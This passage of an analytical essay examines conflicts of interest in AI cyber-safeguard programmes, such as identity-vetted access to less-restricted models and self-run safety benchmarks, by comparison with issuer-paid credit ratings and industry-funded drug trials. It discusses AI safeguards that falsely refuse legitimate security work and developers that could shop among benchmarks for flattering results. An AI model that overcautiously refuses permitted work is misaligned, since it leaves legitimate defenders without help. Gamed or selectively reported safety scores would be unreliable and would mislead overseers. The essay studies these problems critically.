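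Showing that a model is dangerous does not show that its maker chose the right response. The argument for Glasswing was that defenders needed a head start. Anthropic said its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But finding a flaw does not hinder attackers until someone repairs it, and Anthropic said the slow part was now checking, reporting and patching what the models found. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This admission counts against Anthropic's own programme, but it also appeared in the launch of a new one, though the new programme includes free scans for open-source projects.

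On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and with Fable 5 it gave up precision by accepting many more false refusals, which affected security professionals. That trade-off may explain the release, though a cynic would say that the earlier warning was for show or that commercial pressure won.

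### Selling fewer refusals

Those refusals create demand for an exemption. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading developers, a problem Scale AI's contest study had also reported. A company that sells a version with fewer refusals has less reason to make its refusals more accurate, since its most frustrated customers can apply for that version.

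The prices suggest that this incentive is weak so far. Anthropic could profit directly from lifting safeguards by charging more for Mythos than for Fable, but it did not do so for Mythos 5 and 5.1. It gains in other ways, because approved customers need a paid plan, the upper tiers require an Enterprise or API account, and a security team that has been through the checks has a reason to stay.

There is also a good safety argument for checking identities. A filter that reads only the text can't tell a defender from an attacker who sends the same request, but knowing who sent it can separate them. Suppose, hypothetically, that defenders send 9,900 requests for proof that a flaw is exploitable and attackers send 100 identical ones. Suppose also that the senders of 5,940 of the defenders' requests (60%) and two of the attackers' requests pass an identity check.

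| Policy | False refusals | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | 9,900 | 0 |
| Answer one in five, whoever asks | 7,920 | 20 |
| Answer only approved users | 3,960 | 2 |

Compared with the middle policy, the identity check halves false refusals and removes nine-tenths of missed harms. No change of threshold could do both. The company can also use what it knows about a customer to be stricter. OpenAI says Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

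The gain depends on keeping attackers out. If the attackers who sent 30 of the requests gained access, missed harms would be higher than under the middle policy, and each of those requests would probably do more damage because the model is less restricted. An identity check establishes who someone is, which is only a rough guide to what they intend. An employee can turn malicious, and a thief can steal an approved account. Anthropic's rules on passwords and access keys are meant to prevent such theft, and its monitoring is meant to catch misuse by approved users. Anthropic normally keeps customers' data for this monitoring, but some customers with an existing exemption can use the programme without having their data kept. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its permissive models where it could not see how customers used them.

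The checks also leave out some honest people. Individuals can't get beyond Defense Access, however skilled. A small testing firm without one of the recognised credentials must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Schneier and Lie worried about specialists in medical devices and industrial controls, whose knowledge the large software companies lack. Defense Access is open to independent researchers, so it should help many of these specialists, but even approved users are still sometimes refused by mistake.

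Vetting leaves the seller's conflict of interest in place but moves part of it from the filter to the people who read the applications. The company loses a sale if it rejects an honest applicant, while the harm from approving a dishonest one falls mostly on others. AppSec Santa (2026), a site about software security, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Such fast approval helps honest researchers but leaves little time to detect dishonest ones. Outsiders could judge this trade-off only if the companies published how many applicants they reject and how many approved accounts they later close for misuse.

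Firms can also sell the model's findings without giving customers direct access to the model. In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its code-scanning product, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Customers pay for the tokens a scan uses, with no separate fee. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because customers can't ask the model to write an attack. That seems right, but a list of unrepaired flaws is also valuable to an attacker, so the protection depends on customers scanning only code they own.

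### Who profits and who decides

Claude Security also competes with products from companies that need Anthropic's model. Claude Security had Mythos 5 on the day of the August announcement, while partners' tools were to get it "soon". Anthropic may have found its own product easier to connect and monitor. Anthropic also decides what those companies may sell. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it builds on the less restricted models, and it can't yet offer one that lets customers write their own instructions to the model. Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, has a large security business, but a small firm may have little choice but to accept the terms.

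Approval already has some marketing value. Escape, a security company, announced within two days that it had joined both OpenAI's programme and Anthropic's. Its customers may take this as a sign of quality, though the programmes check whether a firm is legitimate, not whether its products work.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body that brings together companies and governments might be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing in the medium term. As of December, Anthropic still decides who may use its least restricted models, and the US government helps review only the highest tier.

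## Credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate

Too few AI companies sell both models and safeguards, and their products are too new, for anyone to measure how much this conflict of interest biases their judgement. Credit rating agencies have had a similar conflict for about fifty years, and economists have measured its effects by comparing thousands of ratings with what later happened to the borrowers.

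Issuers are companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely an issuer is to repay. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for issuers that have defaulted, or failed to pay what they owed on time. Most grades have plus and minus versions, and each step on the scale is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade. Three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, dominate the business.

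### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

The first ratings of company securities appeared in 1909 in a book by John Moody, who gave letter grades to railroad bonds, according to *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023). For decades the agencies charged the investors who used their ratings, but that became harder once investors could easily share them. The switch to charging issuers coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974.

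Under the issuer-pays model, the issuer pays for the rating and anyone may read it for free. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, the fee for a $500 million bond would be $212,500.

Investors want accurate ratings, but issuers want high ones because high ratings lower the interest they pay. Regulators made ratings more important by writing them into their rules. Some insurers and pension funds could hold only investment-grade bonds, so the difference between BB+ and BBB−, the lowest investment grade, mattered far more than most one-notch differences. A rating can also be too low, in which case a sound company pays too much interest or can't borrow at all. A stricter rating agency is therefore not necessarily a better one, and the same is true of AI filters.

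### Ratings shopping

An issuer that dislikes one agency's opinion can try another. Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive, said that banks paid only if the agency delivered the rating they wanted (quoted in Skreta and Veldkamp's 2008 slides for *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*). The 2009 paper shows that such shopping inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest.

Suppose a bond deserves an A. Three agencies rate it independently, and each is equally likely to give it an A+, A or A−, so each is right on average. The issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the best. Of the 27 equally likely combinations, 19 contain at least one A+, seven have A as the best rating, and one has three A− ratings. The published rating is therefore too high by an average of (19 − 1)/27, or two-thirds of a notch.

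The bias grows with the number of agencies and with the size of their errors:

| Agencies consulted | Average inflation if errors are one notch | Average inflation if errors are three notches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 2.59 |

Skreta and Veldkamp use the second effect to explain why ratings inflation became obvious only decades after issuers began paying for ratings. Agencies mostly agree about simple bonds, so issuers gain little by shopping for a better rating, but agencies disagree more about complicated ones. An AI developer could shop in the same way by running its model through three unbiased safety benchmarks and publishing only the best result.

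Investors who understood these incentives could discount every rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which some investors take ratings at face value and agencies can understate risk to win business. In the model, inflating ratings is most profitable when many investors are trusting, and competition between agencies can make the problem worse by giving issuers more ratings to choose from.

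### The switch in the 1970s

For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, which let researchers compare the two arrangements on the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P in those years. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. It raised them only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

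Ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

A higher rating isn't necessarily a less accurate one, though. Bonsall (2014) studied the same change in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* and found that issuer-paid ratings were more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. Bonsall attributes this to issuers sharing more private information with an agency they have hired. Weak issuers have the most to gain from leniency, but they may also have the most to gain from showing an agency favourable private evidence, so the pattern in S&P's ratings fits both explanations. The early history is therefore good evidence that who pays affects the rating, but not that the effect was harmful.

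### Structured debt before the 2008 crisis

The evidence of harm is much stronger for the complicated securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pays the income from a pool of loans or bonds to investors in several layers, called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can earn an AAA rating even if the pool contains risky loans. The bank arranging the deal wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accept less interest on it.

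Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs using data from one large agency. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's own model would have allowed as AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. In the 2009 version of the paper, 84% of the adjustments were upward, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The agency was most generous where its model was least so:

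| CDOs, grouped by what the model allowed | AAA share under the model | AAA share the agency gave |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | 85.3% |

The CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, which suggests that analysts did not have good reasons to overrule the model. The manager's experience and protections such as insurance did not explain the adjustments either. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have been rated only BBB on average if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards.

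These results show leniency but don't show that money caused it. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) comes closer to showing this by comparing two departments of the same agency with different financial incentives. It found that the department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored the CDOs afterwards. The CDOs that got the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to lose their ratings later.

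*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If issuers had merely shopped among honest agencies, we would expect the opposite, since a missing rating might be one that the issuer had hidden. The agencies also adjusted their results upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which suggests that they were competing for the issuers' business. However, *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by a single agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as the shopping theory predicts. Issuers probably did shop for ratings, and agencies also loosened their standards to keep them as customers.

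### Agencies that also sell advice

Rating agencies also earn money from other services, which makes them more like the AI companies. They advise issuers on managing risk and restructuring debt, and for a fee they will tell a company how a planned merger would affect its rating. In 2001 Robin Monro-Davies, then head of Fitch, said that Fitch had considered selling such assessments but had seen the potential conflicts. After promising a company an AAA, he said, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". Fitch began selling them the following year. By 2015 Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from other services, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, although some of the customers for those other services were investors.

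Outsiders could not usually see which issuers bought advice from which agency. In 2010, India's securities regulator began requiring agencies to disclose every year how much of their revenue from each issuer came from services other than ratings. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to test whether agencies favoured the issuers that bought those services. They collected 26,760 observations from 2010 to 2015, each covering one agency's rating of one firm in one year. Of the 7,083 firms, 473 bought other services from an agency that rated them.

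Firms that bought other services from a rating agency had ratings about three notches higher than other firms in the same industries. Most of that gap isn't evidence of bias, because the buyers were also larger, more profitable and less indebted. Baghai and Becker therefore compared ratings of the same firm in the same year from agencies that did and didn't sell it other services. They also adjusted for some agencies being more lenient in general. Agencies that sold the firm other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher on average, equivalent to one extra notch for three in every ten such clients.

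Firms that paid more for the services also got higher ratings. Baghai and Becker write that doubling the fees is associated with a rating about 0.4 notches higher, but this seems to be a mistake. They measure fees in natural logarithms, so their coefficient of about 0.4 implies a rating less than 0.3 notches higher when fees double.

The gap was wider where a better rating was worth more. AA− and BBB− are important thresholds in Indian rules and contracts. When another agency had rated firms just below one of these thresholds and the agencies disagreed, the agency selling other services rated the firms about one notch higher. That figure is probably too large, because picking firms that one agency rated low makes any other agency look generous by comparison. Baghai and Becker warn that the way they selected firms calls for caution.

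Using default records, Baghai and Becker found that firms which bought an agency's advice defaulted more often than other firms with the same rating. This is evidence against the explanation that these clients deserved their higher ratings because the agency had discovered hidden strengths while advising them.

| Firms | Average chance of default within a year | Extra chance for firms that bought other services, at the same rating |
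|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8% | about 1 percentage point |
| Investment grade | 1.3% | about 0.7 points |
| Below investment grade | 8.3% | about 12 points |

The last figure is very uncertain because it is based on fewer than 50 observations of firms that bought services. The first is more reliable, and it counters, for India, the objection that Bonsall raised about the 1970s. Agencies may well have learnt more about the firms they advised, but they still rated those firms too highly.

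Baghai and Becker could not tell whether the agencies rated good customers leniently or whether those customers learnt from the advice how to score well on the agencies' models. Investors get a less reliable rating in both cases, though the second requires no dishonesty from the agency.

In their defence, the agencies say that firewalls separate their rating business from their other services, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Indian agencies do sell those services through separate subsidiaries, and the largest agency, CRISIL, has a written policy to protect its analysts from commercial influence. The difference in ratings arose with these firewalls in place, though it might have been larger without them or without the disclosure rule.

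Scale AI is the closest match among the AI companies because it sells data to developers whose models it ranks. Scale might rank a developer's models more leniently if the developer buys its data, or the developer might learn from the data what kind of answer the benchmarks reward. To repeat the Indian study, researchers would need to know how much each developer pays Scale, and they would need many more developers. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, which is a closer tie than any consulting contract.

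### Reputation and competition

A rating is worthless to an issuer if nobody trusts it, so an agency that inflates one client's rating risks its income from all the others. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to nearly $2.3 billion in 2007, so it had far more to lose than one company's fee. Covitz and Harrison (2003) studied Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Becker and Milbourn, who are critical of the agencies, call this evidence strong.

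The conclusion is compatible with the Indian results. An agency that cares mainly about its reputation may still give a good customer an extra third of a notch, because a favour that small is almost impossible to detect in any single rating. Reputation also protects investors best where they can check the agency's work, as they can with companies that publish accounts, and it protected buyers of CDOs much less.

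A rating agency's concern for its reputation can also change. In *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014) found that after Moody's sold shares to the public in 2000, its ratings became more favourable to issuers relative to S&P's, especially for clients where the conflict of interest was greater.

Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch, a competitor, had a larger share of an industry's ratings, although many policymakers had expected competition to make agencies more careful. Their test used Fitch's growth, which was faster in some industries than in others. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. A typical increase in its share (14 percentage points) was associated with a rating one notch higher for about one firm in five, or one in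 nine after more detailed controls.

The ratings also became less informative. When Fitch's share was low, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years, by one of Becker and Milbourn's estimates. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Ratings shopping can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, which gave the agencies less reason to protect theirs.

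That result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argued that unobserved differences between industries could affect both Fitch's market share and the ratings. After correcting for these differences, they found no relation between the two. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance in which a second agency's arrival made ratings more informative. Competition does not always make ratings worse, but these studies give little evidence that it removes a conflict of interest. If developers choose which AI testing firm to hire, a market with more firms could still favor the most lenient.

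### The Dodd-Frank Act and the proposed rating board

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which strengthened supervision of rating agencies, made them easier to sue and required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. The act still allowed agencies to be paid by the issuers they rate.

The Senate had voted for a bolder reform, an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to choose which agency gave a structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid the agency but could not have picked it. In the example of the three honest agencies, this would have cut the average inflation of the first rating from two-thirds of a notch to zero. Agencies competing for work would also have had less reason to please issuers. But an agency guaranteed a share of the work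 might have become careless, so the board would have needed to reward accuracy, which can take years to judge.

The final Act replaced the board with an SEC study. The SEC published the study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it did not create the board. Pollution regulators in India have tested assigning auditors in an experiment, but US financial regulators never ran a comparable trial.

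Smaller changes did take effect. A 2009 SEC rule forbids an agency from rating a structured product it helped design, though Baghai and Becker doubt that anyone can cleanly separate forbidden advice from ordinary feedback. They also note that accounting firms face much tighter limits on selling other services to the companies they audit. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle a Justice Department lawsuit alleging that its business relationships had influenced its ratings.

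Heavier penalties can make evaluators too strict. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, found that agencies gave lower corporate ratings and more false warnings of default after the Act, without becoming more accurate. An AI company that fears lawsuits could likewise refuse more legitimate requests without getting better at spotting harmful ones.

Skreta and Veldkamp found that returning to investor-pays would reduce the bias but could destroy the market for ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings also lean towards what the paying clients would prefer, given the investments they hold. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that issuer-pays gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even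 in the crisis, lower-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted more often than higher-rated ones, although ratings can rank securities correctly and still all be too high.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, warn that audits of AI systems could repeat the failures of other industries where companies chose and paid their own auditors. They cite HireVue, a seller of hiring software that controlled how an outside consultant's audit results became public. An issuer that hides its worst rating has the same kind of control.

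The main difference between the two fields is that credit ratings can be checked against defaults, which are public events with a date and a named borrower. Baghai and Becker could count 706 cases in which a rated firm defaulted the following year, and so show that the higher ratings were undeserved. AI has no comparable record of missed harms. A study could show that a company's own benchmark gives its models higher scores than other benchmarks do, but it would be much harder to show which benchmark was right. False refusals are easier to count than missed harms, so the available evidence will tend to show the drawbacks of strict safeguards more clearly than those of lenient ones.

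Ratings also carried legal weight, while AI benchmarks mostly do not. No pension fund has to sell its shares in a developer because a model's safety score has dropped. This weakens one motive for inflating scores, but it also gives fewer people a reason to check them. If governments begin to require a minimum score to release a model, they will create a threshold like BBB−. The Indian ratings suggest that judges would then face the most pressure over models just below it.

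## Drug trials paid for by the drug's maker

Researchers can test for a payer's influence more directly in drug trials than in credit ratings, which they could judge by waiting to see which borrowers defaulted. The makers of two competing drugs often each pay for trials comparing them. If the drug that does better depends on which company paid, the money is probably affecting the result.

### Why makers test their own drugs

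In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company has to supply the evidence. The most reliable evidence comes from randomised trials, which use chance to assign each patient to the drug, a rival drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment). Each treatment group is called an arm. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them know which treatment each patient got.

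The FDA recommends three to five controlled trials for antidepressants, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, and industry pays for about 70% of trials. The drug's maker therefore produces most of the evidence, but it sends its results to the FDA, whose staff decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency sometimes also asks a committee of outside experts to vote.

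Companies keep running trials after approval, partly to give their sales staff results to show doctors. Merck ran one such trial of its painkiller Vioxx, and its chief scientist described the trial as one of several "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". The approval decision can't screen out weak trials of this kind, because the drug is already on sale. In Oostrom's data on psychiatric drugs, 86% of the results appeared after approval.

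### Comparing trials by who paid

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. Only four papers compared results on side effects, too few to show whether those results differed with company funding.

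Lundh and colleagues attribute the gap to bias, but part of it could have an innocent explanation. A company that spends its trial money on its most promising drugs should get better results than a university that tests whichever treatments doctors are unsure about.

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, looked at trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs directly. They replaced the drugs' names in the summaries with "Drug A" and "Drug B", hid the doses and asked two physicians which drug came out ahead. The physicians picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of 30 company-funded trials (90%). Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which maker had paid. The physicians' scale had no score for a tie, so a minor advantage counted as a win. The 90% figure therefore partly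 measures how companies described close results.

Some of the companies were right. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 such studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone, and risperidone more than quetiapine. These results agree with two of the three claims in Heres and colleagues' title and contradict the third, that quetiapine beats olanzapine.

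Oostrom's study separates the sponsor's influence from the quality of the drug better than either of these. It compares trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

The calculation for the antidepressant paroxetine shows how the method works:

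| Trials of paroxetine against a placebo | Patients who improved on paroxetine | Patients who improved on the placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its maker's involvement | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Without it | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect is how much a product's measured performance changes because of who paid for the test. Here it is 16 − 2 = 14 percentage points. Comparing only the patients on paroxetine would overstate it at 22 points, because patients in the sponsored trials also did better on the placebo.

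Oostrom applied the same idea to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug's lead over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in the trial, was 49% larger when its maker was involved, with a margin of error from about 20% to 78%. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial. When Oostrom compared only trials funded by different companies, the 49% effect rose to 83%, as one would expect if each company biased the results toward its own drug.

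Earlier comparisons mixed this effect with two others. Oostrom found that companies fund more effective drugs than governments and universities do, which makes sponsored results look better without any bias. Companies also test their drugs against weaker treatments. This is a bias, but it disappears when every comparison uses the same treatment. The 49% therefore excludes whatever companies gain by choosing a weaker treatment, and the published research as a whole may favour sponsors by more than that.

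The estimate depends on the trials being equally fair apart from who paid for them. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average, and adjusting for how long each drug had been approved reduces the effect to about 39%. Giving large trials more weight reduces it to about a third. For antipsychotics alone, the effect could be due to chance, so Oostrom's data don't settle whether Heres and colleagues were right about those drugs.

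### How the effect arises without fraud

A sponsor can get a favourable result from an honest trial by choosing what to compare its drug with. *The Intersections of Industry with the Health Research Enterprise* describes an overview of trials from 2006, which found that most industry-funded ones compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. According to the paper, companies thereby avoid testing their products against drugs that might be as good or better. An AI company does something similar when it compares a new filter only with its own models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard.

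The choice of dose can also favor the sponsor's drug. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses increased side effects without helping patients more. Its maker used 2 to 6 mg in some trials. Heres and colleagues found that competitors consistently used more, in some cases allowing 12 mg. Several trials limited olanzapine to 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. The equivalent in AI would be to run a competitor's filter at its most sensitive setting and count the harmless requests it blocked.

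A drug's maker can also influence a trial's result through the choice of patients. In 1996 an independent review concluded that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then paid for a trial that found the herb ineffective against major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were too ill for even the herb's advocates to have expected it to work. Anyone who writes an over-refusal benchmark makes the same kind of choice when deciding which requests count as legitimate.

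Sponsors also choose which outcomes to measure and report. A company whose drug causes little weight gain can compare it, on weight, with a drug already known to cause a lot. The result will be true, but doctors will learn little from it. Heres and colleagues also found reports that gave favourable results in detail but mentioned unfavourable ones only in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out. In two trials, a new drug counted as being as effective as an older one if it had just over 60% of the older drug's benefit. An AI firm makes a similar choice when it publishes a model's false refusal rate without its missed-harm rate.

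Finally, a company can decide not to publish some of its trials. Suppose a drug helps two more patients in every hundred than a placebo does, and chance makes four trials come out at −4, 0, 4 and 8. Their average is 2, the true benefit. If the company publishes only the two positive trials, the published average is 6, three times the true benefit, though every published number is accurate. Issuers that shop for ratings select results in the same way, and an AI company could do so with its internal safety tests.

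This last mechanism seems to explain most of the effect Oostrom measured. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, but results made little difference to publication for drugs whose makers weren't involved. To estimate the size of the bias, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only about one in four (23%). Oostrom then added copies of the unpublished trials with known results to stand in for the missing ones. The sponsorship effect fell by about half if each known unpublished trial stood for four, and by about 90% if each trial in the whole sample did.

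These figures are rough, because nobody knows whether the trials that are still hidden resemble the unpublished ones that came to light. Differences in dose, length and patients explained only about 4% of the effect, but the share could be as high as 45% within the margin of error, and Oostrom couldn't measure everything about a trial's design. Heres and colleagues stress that they had no proof that the design choices they criticised had changed any result.

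### Registration, disclosure and raw data

If the main problem is that unfavourable trials go unpublished, the obvious remedy is to make companies announce every trial before it starts. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals adopted a rule that they would publish a new trial only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient.

Oostrom compared the sponsorship effect before and after the rule, and between registered and unregistered trials. The effect is in standard deviations, so results from different symptom scales can be combined. For comparison, the average drug led by about 0.35 standard deviations.

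| Published trials | Sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| All | 0.17 |
| Published up to 2005 | 0.22 |
| Published after 2005 | 0.07 |
| Not registered in advance | 0.19 |
| Registered in advance | 0.00 |

The fall after 2005 is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between registered and unregistered trials is less certain, because only 12% of the sample was registered. Registration may not be the only cause of the fall, since a 2007 US law required companies to report the results of many trials and attitudes to secrecy were also shifting. Still, this is encouraging evidence for registration, a cheap reform that leaves the sponsor in charge of the trial.

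Registration reveals that a trial exists, but somebody still has to publish the result. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials covered by the 2007 law complied, and that by 2020 the government had never fined anyone for breaking it.

Disclosure rules, which require researchers to say who paid them, are weaker. According to TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for open trial results, Lundh and colleagues noted that journals often fail to make researchers disclose the sponsor's role in a study. Even with full disclosure, readers don't know how far to discount a result. Oostrom cites evidence that doctors trust company-funded trials less, but a general discount penalises careful sponsors along with careless ones. Disclosures are also too common to distinguish one trial from another. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*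 examined 195 drug trials published in 2013 and found that lead researchers had financial ties to the industry in 68% of them.

With access to the raw data, outsiders can check a company's findings as well as discount them. When researchers reanalysed GlaxoSmithKline's data from a trial of paroxetine, they found that the drug was no better than a placebo on any outcome chosen in advance. They also found serious harms, including suicidal behaviour, that the company had played down. Such checks take a lot of work, and outsiders still have trouble getting the data. At a meeting in April, consumer groups raised the need for independent researchers to have access (FDA, 2026).

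As a simpler remedy for unfair doses, Heres and colleagues suggested asking the competitor to recommend the dose of its own drug. AI companies could likewise let a competitor choose the settings for its own filter before a comparison.

### The case for company-funded trials

Company-funded trials are often well run. In the Cochrane review, they were more likely than other studies to have adequate blinding, and no worse on the other standard checks. Heres and colleagues praised company-funded trials for their data management and regular audits, and noted that independent trials are often too small to detect a real difference. The nine independent trials in their review had 9 to 113 patients per group. Academic researchers can also have a stake in the result, such as a theory to defend.

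High standards don't remove the sponsorship effect. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checklists for bias couldn't explain why sponsored studies had more favorable results. A checklist can show whether researchers assigned patients at random and kept doctors from knowing who got which drug, but it usually won't show that the rival drug's dose was too high or that other trials are missing from the published record.

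The practical argument for company funding is stronger. Industry pays for six times as many trials as the US federal government, according to Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*. Heres and colleagues thought public money was unlikely ever to cover all the trials that schizophrenia treatment needs, and preferred to improve the company-funded ones. Oostrom also recommended making companies publish every result instead of excluding them as sponsors, according to Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*. If publication bias causes most of the sponsorship effect, requiring publication would preserve most of the research and remove most of the bias.

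### A regulator funded by the companies it regulates

The FDA's power to refuse a drug is a stronger check than registration or disclosure, because it doesn't depend on doctors reading trial reports carefully. But drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's work since 1992. In the 2025 financial year, industry fees made up 49% of its total budget, according to the FDA. They made up over 70% of its budget for human drugs, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026).

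A drug company has less power over the FDA than a bond issuer has over a rating agency. It pays a fee to have its drug evaluated, but it can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator. The industry's influence comes from negotiating the terms as a group. Every five years, the FDA and the companies privately agree on how the agency will use the money and how fast it will review drugs, and Congress then has to renew the fees. The FDA holds separate meetings for the public, but Ziaks and colleagues found that 45 of 54 participants in the latest completed round had ties to the industry.

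The fees were meant to speed up reviews, and reviews did get faster. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), written on behalf of American business, says that the average review took more than 29 months in 1992, and that the median is now 12 months for ordinary applications and eight for urgent ones. This is a real gain, because slow approval harms patients who could have benefited, much as a false refusal harms an AI user. It is less clear that industry had to provide the money.

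Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on whether the fees drug makers pay the FDA speed up reviews only by funding more resources, and found conflicting answers (*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*). One study found that reviews became 3.3 months faster for every 100 extra staff, regardless of who paid for them. Another found that the fees cut review times by 34% even after allowing for the extra resources, which suggests that the arrangement itself changed how the agency behaved.

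It is harder to say whether the fees make the FDA too lenient. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, reports that the share of drugs the agency eventually approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. The increase could reflect a more lenient agency or better applications from companies. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies of what influences approvals apart from the clinical evidence, and ten of those mainly measured speed.

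The most worrying result, from one of the 15 studies, is that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadlines that came with the fees were more likely to need serious safety warnings or to be withdrawn later. The study also found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. Difficult cases probably take longer, so some of these drugs may have been riskier anyway. If the deadlines caused the problems, a taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines might make the same mistakes, though it would not have negotiated the deadlines with the companies.

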